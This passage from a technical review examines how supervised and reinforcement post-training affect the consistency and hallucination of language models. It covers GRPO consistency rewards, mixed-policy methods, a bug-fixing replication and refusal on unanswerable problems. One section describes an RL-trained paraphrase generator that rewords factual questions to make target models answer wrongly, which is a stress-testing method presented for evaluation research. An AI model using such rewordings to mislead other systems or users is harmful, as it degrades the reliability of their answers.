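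Supervised training brought both SFT copies to 100% on the relations they had trained on but barely changed their results on the new one, with or without the consistency loss. GRPO's advantage may come partly from its more varied data, which covered 19 relations compared with six for SFT. The amount of training also differed. Jiang and Zhai say their comparison doesn't establish a general ranking of the methods. They also chose the first GRPO run as their main result because it did better on held-out relations.

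GRPO may have helped the model use information it already had. On puzzles with up to 32 people, the untrained model answered "yes" to 96% of the original prompts, although a probe could read the correct answer from its activations almost perfectly. After GRPO, this fell to 64%.

### An agreement bonus with no effect

The GRPO reward in these experiments also included a bonus for giving the same answer to different versions of a puzzle. A correct answer scored 1, and any answer could add up to 0.25 by matching the answers to other versions more often than chance would predict. The bonus had no effect in the two main runs.

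The bonus could widen the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, but GRPO removed that change by standardising rewards within each group. Each group contained four yes-or-no answers to one prompt, so all the right answers earned one reward and all the wrong ones another. With three right and one wrong, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.25 and 0.

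Even the correctness reward rarely had any effect, because the four answers to a prompt were usually identical. Only 28 of the 600 training steps in the first run changed the model, and 31 in the second, so all of the improvement came from these few updates.

Jiang and Zhai then changed the method so that the bonus could have an effect. They pooled all 16 answers to the four versions of a puzzle and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. With the bonus, average agreement between versions across twelve held-out relations rose from 82.8% to 84.6% in one pair of runs and from 81.5% to 81.7% in another. Changing only the random seed moved agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so neither gain is clear evidence that the bonus helps.

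The agreement bonus changed the direction of the updates by only about three degrees. When the answers to a puzzle differed, the majority was almost always right, so rewarding agreement had nearly the same effect as rewarding correctness. If the majority had been wrong, the bonus would have worked against the correctness reward. An agreement reward is more useful when nobody can check the answers, but it could not then distinguish a shared error from a correct answer.

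### Rewordings that break correct answers

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train the model that asks the questions. A 3B model was rewarded for paraphrasing a factual question in varied ways that led another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer wrongly. Paraphrases that changed the question's meaning received no reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the meaning was preserved and whether the answers were correct.

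Eight models then answered paraphrases of questions that each had answered correctly in the original wording, with random sampling switched off. On SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts, Qwen2.5-3B got 40% wrong after one paraphrase and GPT-5 got 10% wrong. With five paraphrases, at least one produced a wrong answer for 87% of Qwen's questions and 26% of GPT-5's.

These figures measure only the harm from rewording, because they leave out questions that a model first got wrong and might answer correctly when reworded. They can also count abstentions as failures, as in one printed example where the answer changes from "Spanish" to "unknown". Some failures may also be reasonable answers to a question whose meaning had changed. Human annotators judged that 83% of a sample of paraphrases kept the original meaning, and DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the full set.

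Training the paraphrase generator mattered less than the headline results suggest. On TruthfulQA, one paraphrase from the untrained 3B generator made Qwen2.5-3B fail on 33% of the questions it had answered correctly, and training raised this to 48%. But training also raised the share of paraphrases that kept the original meaning from 65% to 87%, and only those could count as causing failures. Dividing the failure rates by these shares gives roughly 51% and 55% per valid paraphrase, so the generator had mainly learned to write valid paraphrases. When the target was Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3 with only a prompt caused more failures than the trained generator (51% against 46%).

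### Becoming stable and wrong

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrased SimpleQuestions items, paired with the correct answers, then tested it on other questions, each reworded up to eight times. The figures below are shares of all questions and use test paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3.

| Test | Right under every wording | Mixed | Wrong under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
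| SimpleQuestions, before | 5.7% | 36.3% | 58.0% |
| SimpleQuestions, after | 18.3% | 17.6% | 64.0% |
| PopQA, before | 6.1% | 20.4% | 73.5% |
| PopQA, after | 10.6% | 13.9% | 75.5% |

Training halved the share of SimpleQuestions items that the model answered correctly under some wordings but not others. About two thirds of the net decrease went to questions the model now always got right, and one third to questions it now always got wrong. The split on PopQA was similar. Average accuracy across all SimpleQuestions paraphrases rose from 21.6% to 26.3%, but the model lost some correct answers it had previously given under at least one wording.

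The increase in consistent errors could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. A check for disagreement between answers would miss consistent errors, and uncertainty-based methods rarely corrected them in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original model, not with a copy fine-tuned on the original questions alone or on ordinary paraphrases. The comparison therefore can't show how much the difficult rewordings contributed. Some of the gain might come from learning the dataset's expected answer format.

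A shortcut in the training data can also make a model more consistent without making it much more accurate. Jiang and Zhai's puzzle at first listed the people's names in their actual order, and Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on these puzzles scored almost 100%. When they shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62% on one version of the puzzle and 66% on the other, slightly above the 57% and 63% it scored before fine-tuning. Yet agreement between the two versions rose from 65% before fine-tuning to 78%. Much of that agreement came from the model answering "yes" to long puzzles. When a puzzle had 2,048 people and the correct answer was "no", the model was right only about 18% of the time.

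### Staying in character over a conversation

A model can also drift as a conversation goes on. Developers who have language models play patients or students, for example to train AI therapists and tutors, find that the characters change too easily. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few replies. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to stay in character as a patient, a student or a partner in casual conversation.

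They define three scores, and a larger Llama model makes the judgments. Let $P$ be the description of the character, $r_t$ the model's reply at turn $t$, and $J$ equal to 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 otherwise. The first two scores are

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),\qquad C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t).$$

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ is the share of replies that fit the description. $C_{\text{line}}$ is the share of later replies that don't contradict anything the character said before. For the third score, the judge answers questions about the character using the conversation so far, then compares its answers with those taken from the description.

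In casual conversation, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on $C_{\text{line}}$ but only 0.62 on $C_{\text{prompt}}$, meaning that it hardly ever contradicted itself but often departed from its assigned character. Similarly, a patient who stayed cheerful throughout would have a perfect $C_{\text{line}}$ even if the assigned character was not cheerful.

Abdulhai and colleagues therefore based the reward for each reply on $C_{\text{prompt}}$ and trained with PPO. This raised the score by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These must be relative gains, since adding 58.5 percentage points to the untrained casual conversation score of 0.62 would take it above 1. If the comparison started from the untrained scores in the paper, the trained model reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. PPO also scored higher than SFT and KTO, a method that learns from examples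 labelled good or bad without sampling new ones. Those comparisons appear only in a chart.

The same kind of judgment served as both the reward and the main test. The judge agreed with human ratings of prompt consistency 75% of the time for casual conversation and 88% to 90% of the time for patients and students. Human raters agreed with one another only 71% to 75% of the time, so the target is rather vague. Human evaluation of the trained models covered just ten dialogues. A character who kept restating the description would also score well on $C_{\text{prompt}}$, even if the conversation became unnatural.

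### When answers should differ

An open question can have several good answers, so giving a different one each time is not an error. Prabhune and colleagues think some answers should depend on the user. For example, a tutor should adapt to what a student already knows, and medical advice may need to change with age or pregnancy. They think answers should be the same when prompts are equivalent in every relevant respect, as with questions about loan eligibility or warranty terms.

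Deciding what is relevant can be hard even in their own test. One of their example prompts asks which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and adds either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". A scholarship reserved for women would be useful in only one of the answers, but a reward for identical content would discourage the model from mentioning it.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes in tone or opinion. If a simulated patient improves because the therapist gave good advice, the reward can count the improvement as a failure to stay in character.

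## Experiments that combine supervised and reinforcement training

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second. Since 2025, several groups have reported better results from mixed-policy training, which blends or alternates the two. A replication in April 2026 traced much of that advantage to software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines. With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL did better in mathematics than any mixed-policy method in the comparison. Nearly all of this work measured accuracy, so it provides little evidence about hallucination. The few combined recipes that researchers tested for hallucination also changed other things, so the effect of combining SFT and RL is hard to isolate.

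### Three ways to combine the methods

In the standard sequence, SFT on worked solutions comes first, and the developer has to decide when to switch to RL.

A weighted sum trains on both losses at once:

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

At $\mu=0.1$, the RL loss has nine times the weight of the SFT loss. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* that SFT followed by RL is the special case in which $\mu$ starts at 1 and later drops to 0.

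Switching uses one loss for each question, chosen according to the model's success rate over several attempts. If the model fails too often, it trains on a worked solution. Otherwise, it trains by RL on its own attempts.

In all three designs, worked solutions can correct a stable error such as Model A's "Sydney".

### A joint objective and a shared gradient

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the two kinds of training as one objective. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the distribution of the worked solutions, or demonstrations. The model maximises

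$$J_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The KL term equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\log\pi_\beta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\log\pi_\theta]$. Its first part doesn't depend on the model's weights, so lowering the divergence is the same as raising the log-probability of the demonstrations, which is SFT. The gradient is therefore the sum of an RL term and an SFT term:

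$$\nabla J_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta].$$

This KL term pulls the model towards the demonstrations, whereas the usual KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. If the demonstrations are unlike the model's own answers, a larger $\mu$ increases policy drift.

Lv and colleagues then show that the updates in SFT, GRPO and several mixed methods share one form:

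$$g=\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla\pi_\theta.$$

The first factor is a mask that switches off updates likely to move the model too far. $\hat A$ is the advantage, and $\nabla\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes the text more probable. The denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ controls how much the size of the update depends on a token's probability (it is not the frozen reference model in the KL penalty). SFT sets $\hat A=1$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_\theta$, which gives the usual SFT gradient because $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. GRPO uses the group advantage as $\hat A$ and the probabilities the model had when it sampled the answers as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

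From this, Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and RL can train a model jointly "without intrinsic conflict", but the derivation shows only that the two gradients can be added. If a demonstration contains a false answer, SFT raises that answer's probability while the reward lowers it. Even correct demonstrations can clash with the model's own way of solving a problem. When Zhang and colleagues kept $\mu$ fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, the model did worse than with RL alone, and at 0.02 it did about as well.

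The paper also treats the different gradients as noisy measurements of one true gradient, so a good combination of them should have less error. This argument concerns gradient variance, not the stability of the model's answers.

### LUFFY puts an expert's solution in the group

LUFFY, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced, adds demonstrations to GRPO itself. For each mathematics problem, the model writes seven solutions, and an eighth comes from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues had already discarded the R1 solutions that failed a check of the final answer. A right answer earns 1 and anything else 0, and the advantage of each solution is its reward minus the average of all eight. (They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

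If the model's seven attempts all fail, the average reward is 0.125. The expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125, so the model mostly imitates the expert. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 0.875, so the expert's solution and each correct attempt get only +0.125, while the one failure gets −0.875. The expert's influence therefore fades as the model improves, without a schedule to reduce it.

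Because another model, the expert, wrote the eighth solution, each of its tokens should in theory carry a weight of $\pi_\theta/\pi_\phi$, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, partly because the two models may split text into different tokens. The weight is then the trained model's own probability $p$, which DFT also uses as a weight within SFT. Tokens with a low probability hardly count, so training mainly reinforces the parts of the expert's solution that the model would have written anyway. The entropy of the model's outputs collapsed faster than in ordinary RL. Its scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off and ended close to those of ordinary RL.

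Their remedy, policy shaping, replaces $p$ with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1,$$

which strengthens the push on unlikely tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), in which another group reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, reports trying values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for $\gamma$ and also settling on 0.1.

Yan and colleagues prove that training with weighted demonstrations converges towards a point where the gradient vanishes, but the proof only weakly supports the method as they ran it. It assumes the weights are clipped between two bounds, while in practice they leave out the clipping for the expert's solutions. They also set the expert's probability to 1 for every token, which isn't a proper distribution because the probabilities of all possible tokens would add up to far more than 1.

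LUFFY claims to stabilise exploration during training. With ordinary RL, output entropy fell almost to zero after about 200 steps, but with LUFFY it stayed higher throughout. Higher entropy means the model's outputs vary more, so preventing the fall in entropy can leave users with more response drift.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that its developers had already trained heavily on mathematics, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests. The main reported gain, 6.4 points, is over the best earlier method, which used different training data. Compared with ordinary RL on the same problems, LUFFY gained 4.6 points in mathematics but only 0.5 on three tests of other subjects. Training on a plain sum of the RL and SFT losses scored lowest, at 40.1%, compared with 44.1% for SFT alone and 45.5% for RL alone.

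The clearest case for adding demonstrations comes from training Llama-3.1-8B on a hard set of problems. Rewards collapsed to zero under ordinary RL because the model almost never found a right answer, but they rose steadily under LUFFY, which adds demonstrations.

### HPT switches to SFT when every attempt fails

Lv and colleagues propose Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), in which the model tries each problem eight times and $P$ is the share of attempts it gets right. If $P$ is at or below a threshold, the model trains on the worked solution with ordinary SFT; otherwise, it trains by RL on its eight attempts. For the Qwen models the threshold is 0, so SFT applies only when all eight attempts fail. This would happen about two thirds of the time for a problem that the model solves on 5% of attempts.

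Lv and colleagues designed the switch to keep RL from wasting updates on problems with no successful attempt, and to keep SFT from overwriting reasoning that already works. The share of SFT updates fell as the model improved and then settled at a low level. HPT averaged 52.7% on the six mathematics tests, compared with 46.5% for their version of SFT followed by RL.

Lv and colleagues ran their ablations on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Raising the threshold to one or two successes out of eight increased the amount of SFT but lowered the average from 41.9% to 38.7% and 39.0%, respectively. Replacing the SFT loss with LUFFY's loss on demonstrations lowered the average to 38.1%, so ordinary SFT was the better way to learn from the worked solutions, at least in this setting. The best threshold seems to depend on the model, since they used two successes out of eight for Llama.

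This switching rule could be a poor choice for factual questions. It applies SFT to the questions the model always gets wrong, which are the ones most likely to teach it to guess, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

### CHORD fades the imitation and weights its tokens

Zhang and colleagues developed CHORD after seeing SFT disrupt a model that already had its own way of answering. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on MATH-500 first fell, then rose above its starting level as the model adapted to R1's style, and finally fell again as it overfitted the examples.

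One version, CHORD-μ, uses the weighted sum and lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so the model shifts from mostly imitating to mostly learning from reward. Accuracy still dipped early in training, and the model fully adopted R1's long-winded style.

The other version, CHORD-φ, keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the SFT loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, which reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns a very high or very low probability. This is meant to keep entropy steady. Entropy rose sharply when the demonstrations were mixed in without token weights, and it collapsed when the weight was $p$ alone.

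The following table, derived from the formulas above, compares how strongly each method raises the pre-softmax score of an expert's token, before multiplying by the advantage or $\mu$.

| Token's probability | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
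| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

LUFFY and CHORD-φ treat unlikely tokens differently. LUFFY gives a token the model rates at 1% probability a training signal about nine times as strong as one rated at 90%, close to the ratio in SFT. CHORD-φ gives the two about equal signals and concentrates on the tokens in between. Yan and colleagues regard unlikely tokens as skills the model has yet to learn, while Zhang and colleagues regard the most unlikely ones as a threat to what it can already do. In a factual answer, such a token might be a name or date the model doesn't know, and CHORD-φ would do less to teach the model to state it, though neither group tested this.

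CHORD-φ scored 62.5% on the AMC mathematics competition, compared with 58.4% for the best SFT model followed by RL and 52.1% for RL alone. On the harder AIME competition, it led SFT followed by RL by only about one point. On tool-calling tests with a 3B Llama model, it scored 78.5% and RL alone scored 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues picked the best SFT checkpoint by its score on the test set, which favours the baseline. But the checkpoint that scores best after SFT may not be the best starting point for RL. On the tool-calling tests, RL did better when it started from a model given one pass of SFT than from the best-scoring SFT checkpoint.

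Both versions of CHORD also earned higher rewards than RL alone on medical questions whose answers could not be verified automatically. This could be relevant to hallucination, but the reward does not measure how many statements are false.

### A replication that fixed the baselines

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in widely used training software that had made SFT look worse than it is.

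The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of examples is often too big for the memory of the graphics processors, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once. To save more memory, it can keep the optimizer, which computes the update, on the computer's main processor. With this setting, DeepSpeed copied over only the gradients of the first micro-batch. If a batch of 64 examples ran as eight micro-batches, only 8 examples affected the update. The bug dated from September 2024, produced no error message and affected several popular tools built on DeepSpeed.

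The other bug was in how some tools averaged the loss. SFT should average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, but these tools averaged each mini-batch first and then averaged those results. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty method gives 1.5 because it accidentally weights the loss on each token in the small mini-batch nine times as heavily as the loss on a token in the large one.

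Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times for each version. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both bugs | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| Independent software without the bugs | 53.8% |

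The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point loss. The match with independently written software is good evidence that the fixes are right, and DeepSpeed's developers have accepted the optimizer fix. The mixed-policy methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of their SFT baselines.

Poor settings can weaken a baseline just as a bug can. The SFT baseline for SRFT, which sums the supervised and reinforcement losses with a weight based on entropy, had a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, SFT scored 48.3%, compared with 53.8% at the higher rate. Using the higher rate cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

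They then compared five mixed-policy methods with SFT followed by 500 steps of RL. The table shows averages over the six mathematics tests and over three tests of other subjects.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Other subjects | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2% | 52.4% | New runs |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0% | 59.9% | New runs |
| SFT then 50 steps of RL | 55.6% | 59.2% | New runs |
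| LUFFY | 46.3% | 58.0% | New run |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 56.2% | New run |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | Original paper |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | Original paper |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | Original paper |

ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on problems the model couldn't solve. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest.

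SFT followed by RL led the best rival by 3.8 points in mathematics. SRFT did better outside mathematics, 62.5% against 59.9%, but the 62.5% comes from its developers. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code wasn't public, and it scored only 44.2% in mathematics instead of 53.2%. They may have missed some detail of the method, but SRFT's lead outside mathematics still needs an independent check.

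Three groups have now run the same methods on the same model and mathematics tests, with very different results.

| Group | SFT | SFT then RL | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 44.1% | 48.2% | 50.1% |
| Lv and colleagues | 44.5% | 46.5% | 49.8% |
| Limozin and colleagues | 52.2% | 57.0% | 46.3% |

The first two groups report similar scores for LUFFY, so the third may have run it less well than its inventors did. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each because of the cost. Even so, the corrected SFT score is higher than LUFFY's original 50.1%. The sequence's 3.8-point lead over the best reported score is a fairer measure of its advantage than its 10.7-point lead over the new LUFFY run.

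On Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen much less mathematics in pretraining, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7% on five tests, compared with 33.9% for SFT alone and 21.5% for HPT. At the start of the RL stage, the model already solved about 60% of its training problems, so most groups of samples contained right answers to learn from. LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30%. Earlier papers had given Llama a simpler prompt because it seemed unable to follow the full instructions, but after proper SFT it followed them without trouble.

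The order of training may not fully explain this gap. SFT made three passes over about 46,000 solutions, or about 138,000 demonstrations in total, whereas LUFFY's 500 steps used 64,000. The SFT stage also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, fifty times the rate that *Reuse your FLOPs* gives for LUFFY. A model that starts out weak in mathematics may need more imitation than the mixed methods provided, regardless of the order of training.

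The saving in computation also depends on the number of RL steps. With 50 steps, the sequence needed $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, about half of LUFFY's $6.7\times10^{19}$. By the same count, the 500-step version that scored 57.0% would need roughly twice as many as LUFFY.

Limozin and colleagues tested only mathematical training, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They did not run CHORD, though they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines should be checked, and they could not confirm the software settings behind the ReLIFT and HPT baselines. Their results undermine the published evidence for mixed-policy training, but Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that it might still help if it started from a well-trained SFT model.

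### What SFT gives RL to choose from

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a small experiment that helps explain why a good SFT stage matters. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an artificial arithmetic in which symbols replaced the numbers. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The model could reason forwards, which is easier for the first kind, or backwards, which is easier for the second.

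Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to train one copy of a model on only forward reasoning, one on only backward reasoning, and one on a random mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. The mixed copy did no better than the others because it picked a method at random and often picked the wrong one. During RL on longer problems, the forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%, but the mixed copy reached at least 95% because it had learned which method to use for which problem. The team saw no new methods emerge during RL.

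Only the SFT data differed between the copies, and each result held across three runs, so this is strong evidence that the SFT data caused the differences in results, though the setting was very artificial. For hallucination, it supports Goldberg's suggestion to include examples of declining to answer in SFT, which would give RL something other than confident answers to reinforce.

In the LUFFY and HPT experiments, all the demonstrations were full solutions, and the right-or-wrong reward gave no credit for declining to answer. Training models on factual questions in the same way would probably encourage guessing.

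### Combined training and measured hallucination

FLAME, published by Lin, Gao and colleagues in 2024, was an early recipe for improving factuality. It runs SFT followed by DPO, with changes to the data for both. For questions that call for facts, the SFT answers come from the pretrained model itself instead of human writers, so they should contain fewer facts that the model lacks. The DPO stage adds pairs in which the preferred answer is the more factual one. Its claims were more accurate than those of a model trained with standard SFT and DPO. Both models went through the same two stages, so the improvement is evidence for the changed SFT data and the added preference pairs, but it doesn't show whether two stages are better than one.

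Nvidia's December 2025 report on Nemotron 3 Nano describes a test of DPO with a small supervised loss and a KL penalty. In this test, "hallucination" meant calling software tools that were unavailable to the model, rather than stating falsehoods. Nvidia left this training stage out of the released model. Comparing a model before and after such training measures the combined effect of its components, and another run without the supervised loss would be needed to measure what that loss adds.

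Kang and colleagues' biography experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the RL stage, because they compare the SFT model with copies that then went through RL. However, the researchers didn't train a copy with RL alone or with a joint loss. A full test would train copies of one model on the same demonstrations and the same factuality reward, with equal computation, using SFT alone, RL alone, SFT followed by RL, and a mixture of the two. Limozin and colleagues came closest to that design, but they studied mathematics and didn't measure hallucination.

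### Policy drift and forgetting

Combining the methods might also protect what a model already knows. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, RL improved its answers to users but lowered its scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The developers added a term to the RL objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Adding a pretraining loss term to the reinforcement learning objective makes the model keep predicting ordinary pretraining text while it learns from rewards. This recovered much of the lost performance and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. The term has the same form as the SFT term in Lv and colleagues' joint objective, but it is meant to preserve old abilities, whereas LUFFY and HPT use demonstrations to add new ones.

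Newer mathematics experiments often omit the KL penalty, including those by Yan, Zhang and Limozin and their colleagues. How far the model moves from its starting point then depends largely on the data and the length of training. Answer length is a crude measure of this distance. Before training, Zhang and colleagues' model averaged 659 tokens per mathematics answer, while R1's solutions averaged 6,132. After training, the model averaged 1,423 tokens with RL alone, 2,444 with CHORD-φ and 6,081 with CHORD-μ.

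In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared SFT and RL models that had learned a new task equally well, and found that the RL models forgot less of their earlier abilities. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. RL tends to stay close to the original model because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. In a small artificial task, SFT forgot even less than RL when the researchers chose its example answers to minimize that divergence. This suggests that policy drift matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

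*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) tests SFT followed by RL on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. SFT made the models worse at a variant of the game with changed rules. RL then recovered much of the loss, but could not fully restore performance when SFT had overfitted badly. The paper attributes the damage and repair mainly to changes in the direction of the weights, not to the divergence proposed in *RL's Razor*. It also tests a variant of the training game, whereas *RL's Razor* tests unrelated earlier skills.

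The mathematics experiments show that this repair can be unreliable. The table gives scores on the GPQA science test, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Group | After SFT | After SFT then RL | After RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 24.7% | 24.2% | 40.4% |
| Lv and colleagues | 25.3% | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| Limozin and colleagues | 24.6% | 40.6% | not run |

After SFT on mathematics, all three groups' models scored no better than chance. RL then brought the score back to the level of RL alone in one experiment, partly in another and not at all in the third. Fixing the bugs made no difference to the score after SFT, so the difference in recovery must come from something that score doesn't capture, such as the RL settings or a better SFT model. The recovery to 40.6% also suggests that SFT had hidden the model's knowledge of science more than erased it. Some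 of the low scores may reflect answers that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion, since Yan and colleagues found that SFT led to excessively long solutions.

Lv and colleagues offer different evidence on forgetting. On MATH-500, their HPT model solved 58 problems that the model trained with RL alone did not, and failed 15 that the RL-only model solved. They take the small number of losses as a sign that HPT limits forgetting. But this compares two trained models, whereas forgetting should be measured by counting the problems a model could solve before training and no longer can.

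## Evidence that reinforcement learning can raise hallucination

Reinforcement learning can increase hallucination when it rewards only correct final answers. In a controlled experiment, four small models trained this way on math problems almost never said "I don't know" when a problem had no answer. Adding some unanswerable problems to the training fixed this in three of them. Evidence from released models is mixed. Two reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025 made more false statements about people than an earlier one, but OpenAI reports fewer factual errors from its newest models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning.

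### Problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of RL on how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They count any substantive answer to such a question as a hallucination.

Researchers started with DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 competition mathematics problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini make small edits that left problems unanswerable. An edit might delete a key condition, make it vague or unrealistic, or remove the question itself. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The edited version leaves out the starting number. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits a list from 27 to 44, but erasing 7 from the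 numbers 1 to 69 gives the same average.

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

They report that refusals fell after RL in all four models on three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before RL and 8% afterward. The other three refused 1% or less after RL.

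The paper's headline figure, a drop in refusals of more than 80%, is relative to a low starting point. Before training, the models refused between 0% and 20% of unanswerable questions on average, so they already made up answers to at least four in five. The results for Llama are also inconsistent, because its refusal rate after ordinary RL is 0% to 1% in the main results but averages 20% to 25% in the description of its training curves, which would mean little or no drop.

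### A refusal never earns a point

Every problem in ordinary RL training had a solution, so a refusal always scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the training problems and solves half of the rest. Its average reward is 0.35, so each refusal scores 0.35 below average and becomes less likely. If the model improves until it refuses 10% and solves 80% of the rest, the average rises to 0.72, and each refusal scores 0.72 below average. Training therefore discourages each refusal more strongly as the model gets better at mathematics.

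This is reasonable on the training problems, because refusing a solvable problem is a failure. The harm appears on kinds of questions that were missing from training, such as unanswerable problems. The model learned to answer every question, as this reward's answering threshold of zero would predict, even though it never learned that guessing at an unanswerable problem was good.

### Adding unanswerable problems

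Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each table cell shows the result for ordinary RL, then for the 10% mixture. SelfAware contains general questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Accuracy is the unweighted average of five mathematics tests.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy |
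|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest drops, up to 10 points, were on the AMC competition, but that test has only 40 problems.

Some loss of accuracy follows from the reward. Let $v$ be the chance that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can tell about it, and $s$ the chance that the model solves it if it does have an answer. Refusing earns $v$ on average and answering earns $(1-v)s$, so refusing pays when

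$$v>\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The model should give up on a problem it would solve half the time only if $v$ exceeds one third. For a problem it would solve 5% of the time, a $v$ of 5% is enough, so the model should give up on hard problems even on a slight suspicion.

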